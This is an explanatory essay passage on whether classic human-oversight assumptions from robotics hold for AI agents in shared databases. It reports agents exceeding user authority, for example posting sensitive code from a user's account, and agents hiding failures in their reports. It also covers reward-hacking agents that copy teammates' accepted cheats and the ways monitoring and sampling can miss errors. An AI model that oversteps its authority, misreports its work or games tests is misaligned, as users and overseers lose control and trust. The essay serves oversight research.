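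These advantages are greatest after an incident. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A complete log is excellent for an investigation but much less useful for monitoring, because an agent writes several times faster than a person reads. Reading may not be enough either, since most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a plainly dangerous command that was on their screen.

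An agent's answers are also less reliable than its log. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions and their reports hid failures. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Yue asked her OpenClaw agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act, and it said it did. But she believed it had lost the instruction before it began deleting.

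People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. This may be because nobody can approve every step of a long job.

Some errors don't appear in any single agent's log. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a cluster, a group of computers that runs a company's online services. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their program, and one agent had to find and repair them. The other had to set up a trial copy of one of these services for the next release. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, so the copy wasn't on its list. At 4.5 seconds, the other agent read which version the service was running, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy with that bad version. The repair agent fixed the original at 8.2 seconds.

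Both agents reported success. The repair agent listed the new copy in its closing check but judged it to be outside the job. The copy ended up with the bad version, which would have raised no alarm until customers began to use the copy. It would have had the good version if either agent had finished before the other started. To find this mistake, a reviewer would have to compare both logs and notice the order of two entries less than four seconds apart.

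### Stopping the machine and undoing the damage

Software is easier to stop safely than most vehicles, since pausing an agent between two changes usually only delays its work. An agent can also practise on a copy of a database that includes the real customer records, which is closer to the original than a simulator is to a real building. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database provider, agents created 20 times as many branches (copies that can be changed without affecting the original) as people did and carried out 50 times as many rollbacks. Agents evidently already try changes and undo them routinely.

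Lyu and colleagues built a system in which an agent's tool registers a command to reverse each change before the agent makes it. If two agents' changes land in the wrong order, the system reverses and reapplies them, and it notifies an agent when something it relied on has changed. In ten tests where agents competed for the same data, the system produced nearly the same share of correct results as running the agents one at a time, and was 1.4 times as fast. Without coordination, only 13 percent of trials ended correctly.

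How much can be undone depends on where the change was made. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues point out in *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) that the software coordinating a team of agents can restore its own plan and task list because it owns them. It can't restore a crashed agent's working memory as easily, since a restarted agent may reason differently. Changes to databases and other companies' services are reversible only if somebody staged them; otherwise, someone has to make a second change to compensate for the first.

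Lyu and colleagues add that companies often can't copy a live database for each agent and merge the copies afterwards. This need not contradict the experience at Neon, because practising on a branch is much easier than merging the result into the original, which others will have changed in the meantime.

A reversing command also restores only what the agent replaced. It can separate the father's record from the son's, but it can't recall the invoice. This premise holds better for agents than for many robots while the work stays inside a system that the company controls and has prepared. It fails once the mistake has led to a message, a payment or a colleague's decision.

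### Knowing how the machine fails

A designer who sets a level of automation for a task needs some idea of how often the machine will get it wrong. Software is much easier to test than physical machines, because developers can run an agent on the same task thousands of times without wearing out parts or endangering anyone.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that testing can't cover everything an AI agent might do. An agent is meant to work out its own steps in situations nobody described in advance, so no one can list all the sequences of actions or all the failures. A search robot can also do things its makers didn't expect, though far fewer of them.

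In an October 2026 study, researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what their users had authorised (Zhang, Li et al., 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). They developed these cases into 286 test tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and health care. Each task specified the user's request, what would count as finishing it, and one or more actions the user had not authorised.

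The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each model ran with low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), for a total of 24 combinations.

For 30 of the tasks, each pairing of agent and task was tested three times. Agents finished the task within their authority in 75.7 percent of attempts, and 63.6 percent of pairings succeeded all three times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, only about 43 percent of pairings would have done so. Much of the failure was therefore concentrated in particular pairings, which a designer can find by testing. But a single successful test is weak evidence that an agent will stay within its authority, because in 24.3 percent of pairings the agent exceeded its authority at least once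 in three attempts.

The results also depend on the framework. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5 percent of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9 percent in Anthropic's. *SNARE* (2026), a test of coding agents on harmless requests, attributes 56.1 percent of the variation in a similar failure to the framework. A company that sets an agent's level of autonomy after testing one model in one framework should therefore test again when it changes either.

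### Staying within the authority it was given

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves freely inside a fenced building while supervisors can override it. A fence can enforce the limits of a robot's authority, but an AI agent's authority is often stated in a sentence or two, and its accounts may let it do much more than those sentences permit.

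Zhang and colleagues measured what agents do in that position. Their test environment left unauthorised actions possible but always provided a legitimate way to finish the task. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, which covered 286 tasks and 24 combinations. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's framework. In one task, the user asked an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

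The researchers built the tasks around situations that had led agents to overstep before, so the result doesn't mean that agents overstep in a fifth of ordinary jobs. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, and the count included only the unauthorised actions specified for each task. The rate could be higher or lower in long projects.

Combinations that finished more tasks were no less likely to exceed their authority. The overall rate barely changed with more reasoning, from 19.3 percent at low effort to 19.1 percent at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse.

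In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). The ordinary pressures included expired instructions that still looked current and forbidden shortcuts that were faster than the permitted route, both of which are common in shared databases.

The rate was 14.0 percent when agents consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent for the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and area of work. But they did not assign agents to ask or not to ask, so the questions may not have caused the difference. The simulated user also always answered and never approved a forbidden action, and most employees could not be that reliable. In 68 percent of the runs in which an agent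 both overstepped and contacted the user, it overstepped first.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) found a much larger effect from stating the limits. In a set of paired tests, Claude Code overstepped 17.1 percent of the time without an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, and never with one. Qu treats this as a flaw in tests that state the limits, because the agent may follow the text instead of working out the boundary. A user wants the agent to follow the text, but she can write down only the limits she has thought of, and the agent may lose track of them in a long session.

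Qu also found that OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2 to 4.5 percent, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent for more permissive frameworks. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenHands did about as badly as the other frameworks, at 18.1 percent. Their tasks went well beyond programming and they supplied their own business tools, so the advantage may depend on the setting, and choosing a particular framework may not be enough to keep rates low.

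Mirsky argues that obedience isn't always desirable. A guide dog refuses to cross when a car is coming, and a warehouse robot might rightly break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. The dog's refusal leaves its handler free to choose again, while the robot takes an action that nobody allowed. Similarly, an agent stays within its authority when it refuses to delete records it thinks are still in use, but exceeds it if it moves them to another server for safety. Other people's work may depend on the records staying where they were.

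Instructions alone, then, don't make this premise true. Narrow credentials can enforce part of it, but they couldn't have stopped the forum reply if the agent needed the user's account to read the forum.

### Two managers and one database

The search robots had a single commander because DARPA's rules required one. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) finds that the two main standards for connecting agents, one for giving them tools and one for delegating work between them, also assume a single person or organisation is in charge. That assumption fails when two engineers' agents edit the same program, since neither engineer has authority over the other's agent.

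Suppose a sales team's agent merges duplicate customer records, and a billing team's agent prepares invoices from the same records. Only a team's own manager can stop its agent. At 4:10 pm, the billing manager notices that the sales agent is treating relatives who share an address as one customer, making two wrong merges a minute. She messages the sales manager, who is in a meeting until 5:30. The invoices go out at 6:00, and each wrong merge will take her team 15 minutes to fix.

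| What happens from 4:10 to 5:30 | Who can decide it | Cost to sales | Cost to billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sales agent pauses | Sales manager | 80 minutes of the agent's time | Repair of the merges already made |
| The sales agent continues | Nobody has to | None | 160 more wrong merges, or 40 hours of repairs |
| The sales agent continues, and billing holds the invoices | Billing manager | None | The same 40 hours, and late invoices |

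Pausing the sales agent is clearly the least harmful choice, but the person who wants it paused has to wait for someone with the authority to do it, who loses nothing by the delay. A transfer-of-control strategy represents the waiting cost as a single number, so it doesn't show that billing bears the harm while the sales manager is in a meeting. Someone noticed the problem and knew what to do immediately, but the override latency is still at least 80 minutes, nearly all of it spent finding a person entitled to give the command.

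If the sales manager instead discovers the mistake at 5:50, after the billing manager has gone home, he can stop the merges but not the invoices. The father and son, who will receive the wrong bill, can't stop either agent.

Databases have long had rules for programs that want the same record, but these rules don't solve the managers' problem. The simplest is a lock, which lets one program use a record while the others wait. *Position* (2026), a paper on how agents should share data, notes that an ordinary database operation takes microseconds, while a language model reasons for seconds or minutes. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, standard locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and agents often blocked each other completely. The usual alternative lets all the agents proceed and makes an agent start again if its data has changed. In the tests, this was slower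 than running the agents one after another, and the model read and wrote 1.83 times as much text.

Such rules also determine which agent's work is delayed or discarded. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested locking and a related method on agents that edited and reviewed the same material. Both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session. If the sales agent always reaches the customer records first, a lock would make the billing agent wait every time, even though no manager had decided to give sales priority.

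An assistant made for one user is unlikely to settle conflicts between people well by itself. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, describes assistants that followed instructions from the person with less authority or handled conflicting requests inconsistently.

Qian and colleagues propose that agents announce what they intend to change before they change it. If two plans overlap, the system reports a conflict. If nobody resolves it in time, the system freezes the affected records until an agreed arbiter decides. In the example, this would stop the wrong merges but delay any invoices that need those records. Qian and colleagues showed that the method could save time in a test with three agents reviewing code, but the test didn't show that arbiters would decide well or respond promptly.

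*SARC* (2026) distinguishes actions that need every affected party's authority from actions that need only one party's. Except for emergency overrides, it requires everyone's by default, because an agent that acts on one person's word may lack the authority it needs. Under this approach, either of the two teams' managers could pause either agent for half an hour, but restarting it would require both managers. Someone would occasionally pause an agent for a bad reason, but sales would then lose half an hour, much less than the week of one person's work that billing lost for lack of a pause.

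A delivery robot also encounters people who have no say over it, but a pedestrian can see the robot coming and step aside. The billing manager, by contrast, may not know that the sales agent exists until customers start to disappear.

### Whether agents fail independently

If one search robot gets stuck, the others usually keep working. The fan-out calculation relies on this, and so does the hope that a second machine will catch the first one's mistakes. AI agents, however, can fail together because they share weaknesses or learn from each other's work.

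In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), researchers had models estimate uncertain quantities. Random variation between separate answers was almost completely independent, so averaging could remove it. But the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 by the more cautious measures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasting errors, and reported 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

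Voting doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. These studies concern answers to questions rather than actions in a database, but they give good reason to doubt that a second agent would notice the father and son. Using a different developer's model might help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, although the study of small models found no clear difference between families.

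In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested whether bad behaviour also spreads. Agents were given programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed, or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

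When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

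Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. An honest agent's warning worked well if it came early. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 percent when the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted.

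Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and on another problem no agent in the networks cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the faulty test gave agents an unusually strong reason to copy it. The closest equivalent in the customer database would be an automatic check that no duplicates remain. An agent could pass it by merging every doubtful pair, and other agents could see in the log that this had worked.

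### What spreading errors do to sampling

This matters for an employee who supervises by reading 50 merges a week. Suppose she has ten agents, and one merge in 20 is bad. If she draws the 50 at random from all the merges, she has a 92 percent chance of finding a bad one, whichever agents made them. But she might save effort by reading 50 merges from one agent. If all the bad merges come from a single agent, and half of that agent's merges are bad, her chance falls to 10 percent. Reading five merges from each agent, still 50 in total, would raise it to 97 percent.

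The spread of cheating is a further problem for sampling, because a sample shows only how agents behave at the time it is taken. In Vaid's networks, someone who checked 50 of the 256 agents at the start would have missed the planted cheater about four times in five. Three rounds after the cheating began to spread, nearly a third of the agents were cheating. A weekly sample would probably catch that, but only after the damage was widespread.

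Sampling may help an error spread. The employee doesn't read most of the merges, so the bad ones among them stay in the log as completed work. Agents copied accepted work most readily. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The database log could mark merges as unchecked until somebody examines them.

When she finds a bad merge, she should reverse it, then find out which agents have read it and examine their work next. In the networks, this would have been about 22 times as productive as checking agents without a cheating neighbour. She could also remove the bad example from the shared log, though nobody has yet tested whether that stops the copying. Keeping the agents' records separate would prevent the copying, but it would also stop the agents from building on each other's good work.

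### How the premises stand

The table compares robots with a limited job in a limited place and AI agents that work in systems other people also use.

| Premise | Robots | AI agents in shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| The person can see an error in time | Partly true. The view is incomplete, but many robots move slowly enough to watch | Often false during the work. Complete logs make errors easier to trace afterwards, unless they arise between agents |
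| The override works, and people can bear or undo earlier damage | True for slow robots, doubtful for cars and weapons | Often true where the company stages changes and keeps copies. False for sent messages and for changes others have built on |
| The designer knows the failures well enough to set levels | Mostly true for a fixed task | True only for tested tasks, and only until the model or framework changes |
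| The machine stays within its authority | Mostly true, because fences and limited reach enforce it | Unreliable when it rests on instructions, better when credentials enforce it |
| One person or chain of command has authority over everything affected | Usually true on a closed site | Often false, and the person who bears the cost may have no override |
| Team members fail independently | Roughly true, though identical robots can share a fault | Doubtful. Models share errors, and some agents copy each other's violations |
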